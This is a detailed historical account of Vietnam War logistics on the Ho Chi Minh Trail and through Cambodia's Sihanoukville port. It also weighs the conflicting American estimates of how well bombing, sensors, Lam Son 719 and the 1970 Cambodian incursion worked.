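Splitting the journey into legs limited how much one attack could destroy or delay, though a crate still travelled the same distance under the bombers. A convoy of fifteen trucks carried about 45 tons, or three tons each, while the rest of the supplies waited in depots or travelled on other legs. If a bomb cut the road at Tchepone, the stations further south could keep delivering from their own stocks while engineers repaired it. A station that lost trucks took replacements from the next station north, which did the same in turn, all the way back to North Vietnam. A captured driver could describe only the roads he used.

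The depots between the legs of the route were a weak point. Early in 1971 aircraft hit a warehouse near Ban Bac, the largest the CIA knew of in the southern panhandle, and destroyed 900 tons of supplies, or about 300 truckloads. The CIA called it the largest loss to air strikes on the Trail up to then. Group 559 normally spread its stores over many small buildings, but this warehouse held far more than any convoy.

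Relays also needed many trucks for the amount they delivered. The CIA thought there were about 2,500 trucks in the panhandle in early 1971, with no more than half on the road on any night. If half of those were returning empty, about 625 carried cargo, some 1,900 tons in all. Cargo had to travel nearly 500 kilometres to reach the southern end of the panhandle, which took fifteen trips of about 32 kilometres each. The whole fleet could therefore move only about 125 tons a day from one end to the other.

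### The dry season and the rains

Rain governed the Trail's year. In the panhandle the dry season runs from October to about mid-May. During the rains the roads turned to mud and many fords became impassable. The CIA had learned to recognise a cycle:

1. In late September or October, engineers brought bulldozers out of the caves where they had spent the rains, and reopened the roads in about a month.
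2. Trucks then restocked the Trail itself with food and fuel for its own staff and for the soldiers who would walk through. This took up most of December.
3. Around the start of January, Group 559 began what it called its "general offensive", a push to send supplies through to South Vietnam and Cambodia.

The push moved south in stages, because each station worked hardest once the station to its north had filled its depots. In the 1969–70 season it reached Ban Bac in mid-March. Traffic through the northern crossings began to slow at about that time, though the crossing near the demilitarised zone stayed busy well into April.

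Much of Group 559 returned to North Vietnam in the wet seasons of 1967 and 1969. It stayed in 1968 to handle the replacements for that year's heavy losses, and again in 1970, when Hanoi feared that the allied troops who had entered Cambodia would attack Laos next.

### How much arrived

In 1971 the CIA admitted that it had no reliable figure for what entered, crossed or left the panhandle. Watchers at the Mu Gia Pass had been able to count trucks earlier, recording 2,294 between December 1964 and May 1965, about thirteen a day. Once there were three crossings and dozens of bypasses, nobody could watch every route. A newer method based on electronic sensors sometimes contradicted the agency's other evidence.

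| Period | What the figure measures | Tons a day | Tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Capacity, by Vietnamese figures | 20–30 | 7,000–11,000 |
| 1965, dry season | Traffic, by US Defense Intelligence Agency estimate | 90 | no figure |
| 1965 | Traffic, by estimate of the US command in Saigon | 195 | about 71,000 |
| 1970 | Cargo moved, by Vietnamese figures | about 110 | 40,000 |
| 1–20 January 1971 | Cargo passing from station 14 to station 32, in CIA records | about 140 | no figure |
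| 1959–75, average | Deliveries to the South, by Vietnamese figures | about 85 | over 31,000 |

The two American estimates for 1965 differ by a factor of two, so they are a poor guide to the real flow. The Vietnamese totals for the whole war also vary, from just over a million tonnes to VietnamPlus's 1.5 million, not counting petroleum. The lower total includes more than 500,000 tonnes that reached the South. The people and vehicles on the Trail used much of the rest, and some went to the fronts in Laos and Cambodia.

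The cargo recorded in January 1971 shows how large the Trail's own needs were. Of 2,811 tons, 55 percent was food, 31 percent was fuel and only 14 percent was arms, ammunition and equipment. The food alone would have given about 70,000 people a kilogram each every day, so much of it probably went to the Trail's own staff and to soldiers on their way south. Arms, ammunition and equipment came to only about 20 tons a day, but in 1967 the communist forces in South Vietnam had needed just 34 tons a day of outside supplies of all kinds, and the CIA thought the nightly shipments of arms and ammunition were enough to keep a serious war going.

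### Soldiers on foot

For most of the war, soldiers walked south on paths well away from the truck roads. They stopped at small stations about a day's march apart, where staff gave them food, shelter and basic medical care. By 1965 there were 45 stations, so walking the whole chain would have taken at least six weeks. Guides met halfway between stations and handed over their groups, so each guide knew only a short piece of the route. The men usually marched by day, in platoons or companies about 100 yards apart, and changed the leaves on their packs to match the plants around them.

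Because Group 559 kept soldiers and cargo apart, most of the infiltrators whom the Americans and South Vietnamese captured knew very little about how the supplies moved.

Americans overestimated the early infiltration but later undercounted the Trail's staff. Their infiltration estimates for 1961 to 1964 total about 38,600 people, while later Vietnamese figures give 23,000. McLeroy cites a CIA estimate of more than 630,000 troops for 1966 to 1971. VietnamPlus gives over 1.1 million people for the whole war, and Air & Space Forces Magazine says as many as a million. These totals are broadly compatible, since hundreds of thousands more could have gone south between 1972 and 1975.

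By the end of the war, soldiers travelled the trail by truck. Nguyen Van Ninh, who served in a transport division with 2,600 vehicles, told VOV, Vietnam's state broadcaster, that more than 1,000 trucks carried most of the army's 1st Corps from Quang Tri, near the old demilitarised zone, to join the final campaign against Saigon. Two drivers shared each truck and drove day and night through Laos. They could drive in daylight because American bombing there had ended two years earlier.

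### The people of the Trail

General Phan Trong Tue succeeded Vo Bam in 1965, and Dong Sy Nguyen took over in 1967. Under Nguyen, Group 559 grew to several divisions. Its political commissar, Dang Tinh, wrote a poem in 1971 to the young drivers whose hair had turned white with dust. He later died on the Trail.

Many of the workers were not soldiers. Youth volunteers repaired roads. The army reporter met a unit of them, mostly young women, each with a small embroidered pillow tied to her heavy pack. Women also worked as guides, nurses, porters and mechanics.

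Accounts of the Laotian villagers' role differ completely. VietnamPlus describes people who sheltered the Vietnamese "wholeheartedly" as members of their own families. McLeroy claims that Group 559 used 300,000 Laotian men, women and children as forced labour. He gives no source, and the number would be roughly a tenth of the population of Laos at the time. It is conceivable only if it counts everyone who did any work over sixteen years. But villagers in areas that a foreign army controlled could not easily refuse to carry loads or hand over rice, so there was probably a good deal of compulsion that the official account leaves out.

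According to People's Army Newspaper's *PM lauds Truong Son soldiers on Ho Chi Minh Trail anniversary*, nearly 20,000 soldiers and young volunteers died and more than 30,000 were wounded. The main Truong Son cemetery alone has 10,333 graves. McLeroy's estimate is far higher. He writes that a fifth of the soldiers who went south died on the way, 98 percent of them from illness, accidents, hunger or exhaustion. With the CIA's estimate of 630,000 troops, that would mean 126,000 deaths, only about 2,500 of them from air attacks.

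McLeroy again gives no source, and such losses would have crippled the army that Hanoi was trying to build up in the South. Disease was a danger, and the army packed malaria medicine for Group 559 from the beginning. But the official toll seems to cover the people who worked on the Trail and may leave out those who fell ill while walking through. The true number of deaths is probably above 20,000, but no available count shows by how much.

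## American attempts to cut the Trail

From 1968 to 1972 the United States tried to stop traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail with electronic sensors and several hundred air strikes a day. In early 1971 the South Vietnamese army invaded Laos to attack the Trail. Neither effort stopped the trucks for long, partly because the communist forces in the South needed so few supplies from the Trail.

### Why a small requirement is hard to block

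Everything that enters a supply route has to go somewhere:

**Input = throughput + losses + consumption on the way + additions to stocks**

Bombing mainly affects how much is lost on the way, though it can also make the sender use more fuel and labour. The sender decides how much to send. Suppose an army needs 35 tons a day and one ton in five gets through. The sender must send 175 tons, or 44 truckloads of four tons. If heavier losses mean only one ton in ten gets through, the sender needs to send 350 tons, or 88 truckloads. That is expensive, but a sender with spare trucks and fuel can manage it.

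The Americans estimated that the Trail had to deliver 35 tons a day, almost the same as the estimate of outside supplies for 1967. Gilster (1993), in *The Air War in Southeast Asia*, puts the total needs of the communist forces in South Vietnam between 1968 and 1972 at about 240 tons a day, including 205 tons of food, most of it from South Vietnam or Cambodia. Gilster, an economist who analysed the campaigns for the US Air Force, warns that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. But even twice that amount, 70 tons a day, would have filled only 18 trucks.

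Gilster compares Laos with Italy in 1944, where Allied aircraft tried to starve the German armies of supplies. The German transport network could carry more than 90,000 tons a day, but the armies needed less than 5,000. During two months of bombing, their stocks of ammunition grew. Then the Allies attacked on the ground, and the Germans had to move men and shells quickly over damaged roads and railways. At that point the bombing contributed a great deal to their defeat. In Laos the Americans were trying to starve an army that could usually choose when to fight, and so could limit how much it consumed.

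### Sensors, a computer and gunships

In 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted an alternative to bombing North Vietnam. A group of scientists proposed a barrier against infiltration, part of it manned and part electronic. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, describes how the manned part shrank to four strongpoints south of the demilitarized zone. The electronic part went to Laos. It became the basis of Commando Hunt, a series of air campaigns that began in November 1968, when the end of Rolling Thunder had freed aircraft for the Trail. The system worked in four steps:

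1. Fast jets dropped sensors in strings beside known roads. Seismic sensors stuck in the ground and detected vibration, while acoustic sensors hung in the trees and picked up sound.
2. An aircraft circling out of range of most guns relayed their signals to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand.
3. Analysts there used an IBM computer to work out the number, direction and speed of the trucks from the order in which the sensors reacted.
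4. The centre told aircrews where to look. If trucks passed one string and never reached the next, the analysts suspected a truck park between them.

HistoryNet puts the number of sensors at 20,000, but Nalty counts just over 800 in the field during the 1970–71 dry season. The sensors' batteries soon ran down, so the larger number may include all those that aircraft dropped over the years.

The sensors could not show a truck or its exact position, so crews often scattered bombs over a wide area. Major General Alton Slay, who directed operations for the Seventh Air Force, the American air command in Saigon, doubted that anyone could prove these timed night strikes had destroyed a single truck. PAVN soldiers drove animals past the seismic sensors to simulate traffic and moved acoustic sensors to quiet places. In one recording, a sergeant who wanted cloth for his girlfriend's dress sent a man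 up a tree for a sensor's parachute.

The best truck hunters were gunships, transport aircraft with night-vision equipment and cannon that fired from the side. They were slow, so each normally flew with three F-4 escorts. Gilster and three colleagues used weekly data from the 1970–71 campaign to estimate what each kind of sortie achieved:

**Q = G^1.31 × F^0.57 × R^0.33 × D^0.28 × S^−0.85**

Q is the input in one week minus the throughput six weeks later, because supplies normally took six weeks to cross Laos. G is the number of gunship sorties with their escorts. F is the number of fighter sorties against trucks and depots, R the number against roads, and D the number in support of ground troops. S is the number of southbound trucks the sensors detected. By the exponents, a 1 percent increase in gunship sorties was associated with a 1.31 percent increase in Q, compared with 0.33 percent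 for sorties against roads. A gunship sortie with escorts cost $52,300, nearly six times as much as a fighter sortie.

The equation has an important weakness because Q counts as a bombing success all supplies that the Americans did not detect leaving Laos, including any that left on roads they had not found.

### Four dry seasons

Odd-numbered campaigns covered the dry seasons, when most of the traffic moved. The table uses Gilster's figures and combines fighter, gunship and B-52 sorties.

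| Campaign | Strike sorties a day | Input, tons | Throughput, tons | Share that came out | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, 1968–69 | 423 | 45,000 | 8,500 | 19% | 6,000 |
| III, 1969–70 | 319 | 54,000 | 19,000 | 35% | 10,000 |
| V, 1970–71 | 304 | 61,000 | 7,000 | 11% | 20,000 |
| VII, 1971–72 | 216 | 31,000 | 5,000 | 16% | 10,000 |

Over the first three of these campaigns, 160,000 tons of supplies entered the Trail and 34,500 tons came out. Sorties fell by half between the first campaign and the last because the United States was withdrawing from the war. Gunship sorties partly made up for this, rising from two a day to thirteen.

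Commando Hunt V looks like the most successful campaign of the series. Over its 203 days, about 300 tons of supplies a day entered the Trail and 34 tons came out. But 34 tons a day was almost exactly what the communist forces in the South were thought to need, although they had to save some of it for the rainy season.

Bombing destroyed only part of the other 54,000 tons. Some 40,000 to 50,000 people worked on the Trail in Laos, and at a kilogram of food a day each they would have eaten 8,000 to 10,000 tons. Fuel made up 31 percent of the cargo that the CIA recorded at one station in January 1971. If that share held for the whole campaign, about 19,000 tons of the cargo entering the Trail was fuel, and the Trail's own trucks probably burned most of it. Food and fuel could therefore account for about half of the missing tonnage even without any losses to bombing. The rest was lost to bombing,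 went into storage, fed soldiers walking south or left Laos undetected.

Arms, ammunition and equipment made up 14 percent of the same January cargo. The same share of the whole campaign's cargo would be about 8,500 tons, not much more than the 7,000 tons the Americans believed had come out of the Trail. If most of what came out was weapons and ammunition, the bombers destroyed only a small part of the cargo that mattered most in the South. This estimate is rough because the records cover three weeks at one station.

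American officials disagreed widely about how much of the supplies sent down the Trail got through. The Seventh Air Force reported that 11.7 percent did during Commando Hunt V. General William Momyer, a former commander of that force, later said about a quarter, which would be 15,000 tons. Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Defense Department, thought that more than two thirds of what started down the Trail reached the battlefield. Nalty reports all three estimates. Thayer's is hard to reconcile with the amount the Trail itself consumed, unless he excluded those supplies.

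### More trucks destroyed than existed

The truck claims were even less reliable. During Commando Hunt V, American intelligence thought 2,500 to 3,000 trucks were in Laos at any time. The claim of 20,000 destroyed or damaged would mean that aircrews had hit the equivalent of the entire fleet about seven times in under seven months.

Air force statisticians estimated that about 60 percent of the trucks hit in the first campaign were out of action. The same rate in Commando Hunt V would have put 12,000 trucks out of action, but North Vietnam had acquired fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970. The CIA pointed out that the air force's claim of 12,368 trucks for 1970 was 6,000 more than the agency believed existed in all of North Vietnam.

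Aircrews had to judge their results at night, through jungle and smoke. Some gunships recorded their attacks on videotape, but fires and explosions blinded the cameras, and photo interpreters could confirm no more than half of the reported hits. A hit did not always destroy a truck, and mechanics could repair damaged ones or strip them for parts. Earl Tilford, an air force intelligence officer who later became a historian, once told a general at a briefing in Saigon that aircraft had destroyed or damaged over 300 trucks in one night. The general concluded that North Vietnam was finished as a military force, but traffic on the Trail was just as heavy the following night.

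HistoryNet also gives the air-power writer John Correll's defence of the pilots' claims. He argued that the CIA's methods could cut those claims by as much as 75 percent without good reason. He added that Hanoi was importing 4,500 to 8,000 trucks a year, so it was clearly having to replace many of them. But because the fleet did not shrink, losses could not have exceeded imports. Even at 8,000 a year, Hanoi would have imported only 32,000 trucks in four years, while the air force claimed 46,000 destroyed or damaged in the four dry seasons. That figure might be possible as a count of hits, some of them on the same truck, but not as a count of trucks lost.

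The CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970) gives a more believable figure of 24 trucks effectively lost each day in the 1969–70 dry season. Over six months that is about 4,300 trucks, less than half of what the air force claimed. These losses were serious, but the Soviet Union and China could replace the trucks.

### The build-up before the 1972 offensive

On 30 March 1972 PAVN invaded South Vietnam with tanks and heavy artillery. The Americans believed only 5,000 tons had come down the Trail since November. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the US Air Force in the Pacific, asked his staff how they had missed so many tanks, trucks and guns. C. V. Sturdevant, one of his analysts, replied that the sensors had covered only the roads the Americans knew about. Photo interpreters had found some 300 miles of previously unknown road during that dry season alone.

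By then aircrews also had more trouble reaching the roads they knew about. The number of anti-aircraft guns on the Trail had doubled in 1971, to about 1,500. Surface-to-air missiles drove the B-52s away from two of the main passes and kept gunships off some of the busiest roads. On 28 March a missile hit a gunship southwest of Tchepone and killed everyone on board.

Gilster argues that the low throughput figures could still be right, because the southern forces had fought little for several years and could have saved supplies. At 35 tons a day, they needed about 43,600 tons from the Trail between November 1968 and March 1972, and Gilster's estimates imply that they received about 7,000 tons more. In April and May 1972 they needed 5,300 tons from the Trail and the demilitarized zone and received 4,600, so the offensive used up only a tenth of the reserve.

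The argument shows that a small flow can support a large offensive if the army stockpiles enough supplies beforehand. But the estimates of need left out motor fuel, which analysts considered minimal, and an army with tanks needs a lot of it. Sturdevant's admission is also strong evidence that the throughput figures were too low, though nobody can say by how much because the missing traffic was never observed.

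The lack of a major communist offensive in the spring of 1971 is weak evidence that Commando Hunt V worked, though Momyer thought it was proof. Communist shelling and rocket attacks fell from 216 a month during the first campaign to 138 during the third, even though the estimated throughput of supplies more than doubled. Hanoi evidently had other reasons for keeping the war quiet, such as waiting for American troops to leave.

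### What interdiction cost each side

Gilster argues that interdiction added to the war's economic burden on Hanoi, because the workers, engineers and trucks on the Trail could not be used to rebuild an economy that had never recovered from Rolling Thunder. The CIA similarly judged that air strikes and raids during the 1970 rainy season, which destroyed few supplies, mattered more for the labour they tied up and the difficulties they caused.

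In 1968, however, the CIA had concluded from three and a half years of Rolling Thunder that Hanoi could send the South as many men and supplies as it thought necessary, although the bombing had affected the ease, speed and cost of deliveries. These two positions are compatible, and Gilster accepts both, judging that the damage was real but no more than Hanoi would tolerate. Thayer thought that interdiction probably did put a ceiling on the fighting in the South, "but it was pretty high".

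The campaign also cost the United States much more than it cost North Vietnam and its allies. China and the Soviet Union replaced much of what North Vietnam lost. The United States spent more than $2 billion on sensors, computers, guided bombs and aircraft modifications, and about $200 million a year to run the system. Gilster puts the direct cost of air operations over Laos from October 1970 to June 1971 at another $1.1 billion, more than twice the CIA's estimate of all the military aid that Hanoi's allies sent in 1972. During Commando Hunt V, the direct cost was about $16,000 for each ton of supplies that entered Laos but did not leave it, for whatever reason.

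The United States lost more than 150 aircraft in the four dry-season campaigns. North Vietnam lost more lives, but its leaders were willing to accept those deaths.

### Lam Son 719

The first ground operations against the Trail were small raids. In September 1970 about 5,000 irregular troops attacked its western side in a CIA-planned operation. They captured or destroyed 23 tons of rice and little more than a ton of weapons and ammunition, and 147 of them died. But the threat of such raids made PAVN send more troops to guard the area.

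Lam Son 719, in February and March 1971, was far larger. About 17,000 South Vietnamese soldiers were to advance along Route 9 from Khe Sanh to Tchepone, destroy the depots there and withdraw. President Nixon hoped to gain time for South Vietnam to take over the war. The United States supplied aircraft, helicopters and artillery. Congress had banned American ground troops from Laos, so the South Vietnamese units had to leave their American advisers behind.

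The South Vietnamese crossed the border on 8 February. Helicopters landed troops on hilltops to protect the single road, but PAVN was expecting the attack and brought up tanks, artillery and about twice as many men. General Creighton Abrams, the American commander, urged the South Vietnamese to send in more troops. President Thieu feared what heavy losses would do to morale and halted the advance early in March. He would continue only if American ground forces joined in, which the law did not allow.

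On 6 March helicopters landed a small force near Tchepone. It destroyed some supplies and left. PAVN then overran the hilltop positions and attacked the column as it retreated, and the last troops reached South Vietnam on 23 March. Nalty reports that 45 percent of the invasion force, or about 7,600 men, were killed, wounded or missing. The force left behind 96 artillery pieces and 141 tanks and armoured carriers. The Americans lost more than 200 helicopters, including those too badly damaged to repair. The estimate of PAVN losses, 13,000 men, is much less certain.

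On 22 March Nixon said on television that the operation had cut traffic south of Tchepone by "perhaps 75 percent". Abrams's headquarters put the reduction at 20 percent. According to American intelligence, about as many supplies entered South Vietnam from Laos that month as in March 1970. Abrams argued that Hanoi had planned to send more, but this claim is hard to check.

PAVN had moved its trucks to roads further west. Soon after the retreat, sensors detected slightly more southbound traffic than before the invasion, though some of those trucks were probably carrying replacements for what PAVN had used in the battle. The disruption therefore lasted little longer than the six weeks of fighting. More than half of the strike sorties over southern Laos also went to the battle, and only a fifth to the usual targets on the Trail.

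### Would a permanent block have worked?

After the war, General Westmoreland, Abrams's predecessor, still defended his rejected plan to block the Trail. He wrote that at most four divisions, three American and one South Vietnamese, would have stopped the flow of men through the panhandle and shortened the war considerably. They would have held a line of strongpoints across the roads, trails and rivers.

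Lam Son 719 is a poor test of this plan, because the force was much smaller, had no American infantry and was not meant to stay. But it showed how hard PAVN would fight for the Trail, and that its trucks could go round an obstacle. A block that reached only as far as Tchepone would have left the western roads open, and a longer line would have needed more men. Four divisions would have meant perhaps 60,000 soldiers, plus engineers and supply troops to keep Route 9 open under fire. The United States had enough troops in Vietnam in 1968, when it considered the plan most seriously, but sending them to Laos would have weakened the defence of the South. From 1969 it was withdrawing troops from Vietnam.

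Some supplies would have got through even a strong line across Laos. The daily requirement of 35 tons came to 1,400 loads of 25 kilograms each. If porters needed four days to get through the line and back, 5,600 of them could have carried all of it, and Group 559 had at least seven times that many people in Laos by 1970. Until that year, supplies also reached the southern half of the country through Cambodia, and a block in Laos would not have stopped them. A low-level guerrilla war could therefore have continued.

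But porters could not have carried tanks, heavy guns and their fuel past the strongpoints. A block would have done the most damage to the conventional offensives of 1972 and 1975, but by then the United States no longer had the divisions in Vietnam to hold it.

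## Cambodian base areas, the port of Sihanoukville and the 1970 incursion

While American aircraft bombed the Trail in Laos, Chinese freighters unloaded weapons at the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, which was not bombed. Cambodian army trucks took the cargo to communist camps along the South Vietnamese border. Most of the communist forces in the southern half of South Vietnam got their weapons by this route from the end of 1966 until March 1970, when Cambodia's prime minister, Lon Nol, overthrew its head of state, Prince Norodom Sihanouk.

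### What Sihanouk gained

Sihanouk was not a communist. He expected China to dominate the region and hoped to keep Cambodia independent by accommodating both sides in the Cold War, according to *Good Questions, Wrong Answers* (Ahern, 2004), a CIA history of the agency's work on the port of Sihanoukville. He blamed Washington for letting its allies in Thailand and South Vietnam support Cambodian rebels. In 1963 he broke with Saigon and gave up American aid, and in May 1965 he cut diplomatic relations with the United States.

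Sihanouk could not have expelled the Vietnamese communists even if he had wanted to. The CIA's *Significance of Cambodia to the Vietnamese Communist War Effort* (1967) put his army at 32,000 men, with fewer than 5,000 regulars on the 700-mile border with South Vietnam. In the northeast, 1,300 of them watched 300 miles of forest, with more than 20,000 communist troops on the other side.

By tolerating the Vietnamese communist camps, Sihanouk kept Cambodia's army out of a war it would have lost. According to *The Drawdown 1970–1971*, a US Army history (Birtle and Maass, 2019), Hanoi also threatened to unleash the Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communist rebels, if he acted against its troops. In 1967 Hanoi and the National Liberation Front recognised Cambodia's borders, which Saigon disputed.

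Hanoi also paid Cambodia more than $50 million in port fees and transport charges for 21,400 tons of supplies, or about $2,300 a ton, according to a Vietnamese history that Ahern quotes. Poorly paid soldiers and border officials took bribes as well.

### Across the border and back

About twenty numbered base areas lay along South Vietnam's borders with Laos and Cambodia. *The Cambodian Incursion* (Tho, 1979), by a former operations chief of South Vietnam's general staff, describes depots, hospitals, training camps, radio stations and prison camps there, often underground. Some of the Cambodian bases were less than 40 kilometres from Saigon. One, Base Area 367, received all the replacements for communist units around the capital and in the Mekong Delta.

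Large units withdrew across the border to end battles. Three PAVN regiments retreated into Cambodia after fighting the Americans in the Ia Drang Valley in late 1965, and parts of the Viet Cong's 9th Division also withdrew there in 1966. Further south, companies and smaller groups often crossed a short distance into Cambodia to avoid patrols. American ground troops did not follow them in strength, so a commander who was losing near the border could usually save most of his men.

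The CIA judged in 1967 that the Cambodian sanctuary was useful to the communists but not decisive. It noted that the Americans had found two communist strongholds in South Vietnam equally hard to clear, although War Zone C lay next to Cambodia and War Zone D did not. The comparison is weakened by War Zone D's own reliance on Cambodia, since Tho notes that its supplies came through Base Area 351, on the border.

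Cambodia also had surplus rice, which the South Vietnamese highlands lacked. In 1965 communist buyers smuggled out about 5,000 tons. The loss of tax and foreign exchange disturbed Sihanouk, so he arranged an official sale of up to 20,000 tons, and possibly 30,000, for the following year. By early 1970 communist forces in the highlands and southern Laos had received 64,200 tons. At a kilogram a day each, that would have fed about 43,000 people for four years.

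This rice averaged about 43 tons a day, more than all the supplies the forces in the South had needed from outside the country in 1967. Without it, Group 559 would have had to haul much more food through Laos, or PAVN would have had to keep fewer men in the highlands.

### From the port to the camps

The first Chinese arms ship, the *He Ping*, reached Sihanoukville in December 1966 with 1,060 tons of military cargo. A month later, the CIA judged that Hanoi was unlikely to rely on Cambodia for arms in any major way.

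At least nine more deliveries followed. Cambodian soldiers supervised the unloading and sent the crates by truck to an army depot at Kompong Speu, just off the main road to Phnom Penh. Trucks from the army and a company called Hak Ly then carried them to the border camps. Hak Ly, which looked like an ordinary Phnom Penh haulage firm, was a cover for one of the communists' supply units, according to a PAVN history. Porters and sampans took the goods into South Vietnam.

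The Cambodian army kept about 459 tons of the deliveries, taking as much as a tenth of some. It also received 822 tons of Chinese aid openly meant for it.

*The Sihanoukville Route* (Holdridge, 1971), a National Security Council staff memorandum to Henry Kissinger, enclosed the CIA's summary of the Cambodian records. The table uses the summary's figures.

| Year | Military supplies landed, tons | Ordnance traced to the border camps, tons |
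|---|---|---|
| 1966 (December) | 1,060 | 110 |
| 1967 | 6,200 | 7,740 |
| 1968 | 7,500 | 6,390 |
| 1969 | 6,800 (January–April) | 2,360 |
| 1970, before the incursion | none recorded | 1,600 |
| Total | about 21,600 | about 18,200 |

The ships brought 222,000 rifles, pistols and submachine guns, equal to about a fifth of the firearms China sent Hanoi from 1964 to 1970. They also carried more than 16,000 heavier weapons, 173 million rounds of small-arms ammunition and 5,300 tons of food and medicine. One ship, in August 1967, carried only vitamin-enriched food for sick and wounded soldiers, which the CIA later took as a sign that Hanoi was preparing for the Tet Offensive.

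Deliveries to the camps averaged about 15 tons a day over forty months. This was small, but not far below the 20 or so tons of arms, ammunition and equipment that passed one station on the Trail each day in January 1971. An average shipload would have filled more than 700 trucks on the Trail, and they would have had to drive for weeks under American bombing.

The records show only four overland shipments of ordnance from Laos for the far south between 1966 and 1968. They totaled about 850 tons, under 4 percent of the ordnance for that region, and went by truck and boat through Stung Treng, in northern Cambodia. Because the files are Cambodian, they might omit supplies that came down the border trails without official help. Even if the true overland figure was several times higher, the port was still the main source.

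### Why the more careful estimate was worse

American intelligence agencies disagreed for years about how much weaponry passed through Sihanoukville. In mid-1970 the CIA estimated ordnance deliveries through the port at 7,100 tons, while MACV, the American headquarters in Saigon, estimated 17,800. After the coup, Les Kosem, the Cambodian officer who had managed the shipments, gave the CIA about 12,000 pages of records. The agency's later summaries put the true figure at between 19,000 and 21,000 tons. MACV's estimate had therefore been at most about 15 percent too low, and the CIA's more than 60 percent too low.

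Both had the same reports. Agents had alleged arms shipments through Sihanoukville for about two years before any took place, so the CIA's analysts had good reason to be suspicious. They tested each new report for the agent's access, honesty and consistency, and most failed at least one test.

They did not test their own theory in the same way. The CIA's *Cambodian Involvement in the Supply of Arms and Ammunition to Communist Forces* (1968), written after a team had visited Saigon, stated that there was no positive proof of which route carried most of the arms. It still called the overland route the "basic channel", though one member of the team dissented. The team knew that Hanoi was improving the border trails, that soldiers walked down them, and that enough supplies were reaching southern Laos. This evidence showed that Hanoi could arm the far south by land, but not that it was doing so.

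Two other assumptions pushed the CIA's figure down. Its analysts believed that Hanoi would not depend on a port that Sihanouk could close at any time. Ahern points out that the risk was small, because Hanoi still had the Trail to fall back on. The analysts also underestimated how quickly the port could unload a ship and how much ammunition the communists needed, and they distrusted reports that exceeded either estimate.

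MACV was more willing than the CIA to treat many weak reports as strong evidence when they agreed. In December 1968 its commander, General Creighton Abrams, cited 29 reports, of varying reliability, of communist troops unloading ordnance from Cambodian army vehicles. Considering the reports together was a sensible way to establish that the traffic existed, which the CIA missed by discarding reports one at a time, but it was a poor way to measure tonnage. MACV mistook some grain shipments for arms, and it overestimated some cargoes and underestimated others, so the accuracy of its total was partly luck.

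Politics may have affected the analysis too. Several CIA veterans told Ahern that they or their colleagues had been reluctant to strengthen the case for widening the war into Cambodia. President Nixon was furious about the mistake and demanded "a real shakeup in CIA", which the agency's director, Richard Helms, avoided.

### The secret bombing and the coup

Nixon ordered a study of Cambodia before he took office. In March 1969 B-52s began bombing the base areas, dropping more than 100,000 tons over fourteen months. Nixon kept the raids secret because he feared protests at home, and the air force falsified its records to show targets in South Vietnam.

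Birtle and Maass conclude that bombing could not eliminate the camps, just as it could not close the Trail. But Sihanouk noticed the raids, and a few months after they began he restored relations with Washington. In May 1969 Lon Nol, then a general, suspended deliveries from Kompong Speu, and they did not resume until early 1970. In March 1970 an agent reported that China had just asked Sihanouk to let through another 20,000 tons.

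Sihanouk was in France when anti-Vietnamese demonstrations broke out in March 1970. On the 12th Lon Nol gave Hanoi three days to withdraw its troops, and on the 18th the National Assembly removed Sihanouk from power. The new government closed the port to communist supplies. Nixon wrote in *Cambodian Sanctuary Operations*, part of a report on his foreign policy, that the coup had taken the United States completely by surprise.

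Hanoi refused to withdraw its forces and sent them inland. By 17 April they held three of Cambodia's seventeen provinces. Lon Nol's army had not fought a war for seventeen years. Some of its soldiers attacked the country's Vietnamese minority instead of Hanoi's forces, and South Vietnamese villagers counted nearly a thousand bodies floating down the Mekong. Saigon's navy later evacuated about 70,000 Vietnamese.

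### The incursion

American generals had wanted to attack the Cambodian bases for years, but Johnson had refused. Nixon now had a friendly Cambodian government to rescue, and he also wanted to protect South Vietnam while American troops went home.

South Vietnamese forces began a two-day raid into Cambodia on 14 April. On 29 April they entered the Parrot's Beak, a piece of Cambodian territory that points towards Saigon. On 1 May 12,000 Americans and 5,000 South Vietnamese attacked the Fishhook, about 80 kilometres northwest of Saigon, and further operations spread along the border from the highlands to the Mekong. Nixon later gave the total as 31,000 Americans and 43,000 South Vietnamese, figures the Nixon Foundation reproduces. The U.S. Army's *Cambodian Sweep* gives higher figures, up to 32,000 and 48,000.

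American troops could go no further than 30 kilometres into Cambodia and had to leave by 30 June. South Vietnamese troops, who had neither limit, went as far as 60 kilometres in. *Cambodian Incursion*, a summary from Texas Tech University, reports that they operated there into 1971.

The defenders mostly avoided battle. Their commanders had received warning of the first South Vietnamese attack and moved most of their troops out two days before it. The allies reported killing 11,349 men, which would be 19 to 28 percent of the 40,000 to 60,000 communist troops they thought were in Cambodia. Such a high share is hard to believe when the defenders were retreating.

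The depots were harder to move. In the Fishhook, American soldiers found a base they called "the City", with more than 500 buildings, a swimming pool and 171 tons of munitions. Further north they found 326 tons of ammunition in a single cache. Engineers built a road to carry the ammunition away and blew up what was left.

On 30 April Nixon told television viewers that his troops would attack the Central Office for South Vietnam, the communist headquarters for the southern half of the country. They did not find it. Birtle and Maass write that the headquarters was never one of the planners' main objectives, because its staff could probably slip away.

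### Time gained and a closed port

In his *Address to the Nation on the Cambodian Sanctuary Operation* on 3 June, Nixon called the operation the most successful of the war. When the Cambodian records arrived, they gave Helms reason to worry about that claim, and he warned Kissinger that a reporter could compare the captured supplies with what the communists had received. Holdridge agreed and advised limiting the CIA's summary to selected people "who would not misuse it".

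| | Received, 1966 to early 1970 | Captured in 1970 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual weapons | 222,000 | 22,892 | 10% |
| Heavier weapons | 16,000 | 2,500 | 16% |
| Small-arms rounds | 173 million | 15 million | 9% |
| Cambodian rice, tons | 64,200 | 7,000 | 11% |

The comparison slightly understates the operation's success, because the communists had already fired much of the ammunition and eaten most of the rice. The allies captured or destroyed about 2,500 tons of ammunition, equal to five or six months of deliveries to the camps at 15 tons a day. South Vietnam's general staff and MACV expected Hanoi to need six to nine months to reorganise and partly restock its bases.

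The loss of the port of Sihanoukville mattered more. Holdridge (1970), in *A New Estimate of Communist Supplies Delivered Through Sihanoukville*, saw two possible explanations for the large tonnage the CIA had missed. Either the communists had hidden the extra supplies and could live on them for a while, or they were using far more than anyone had thought, in which case the closure would hurt them badly.

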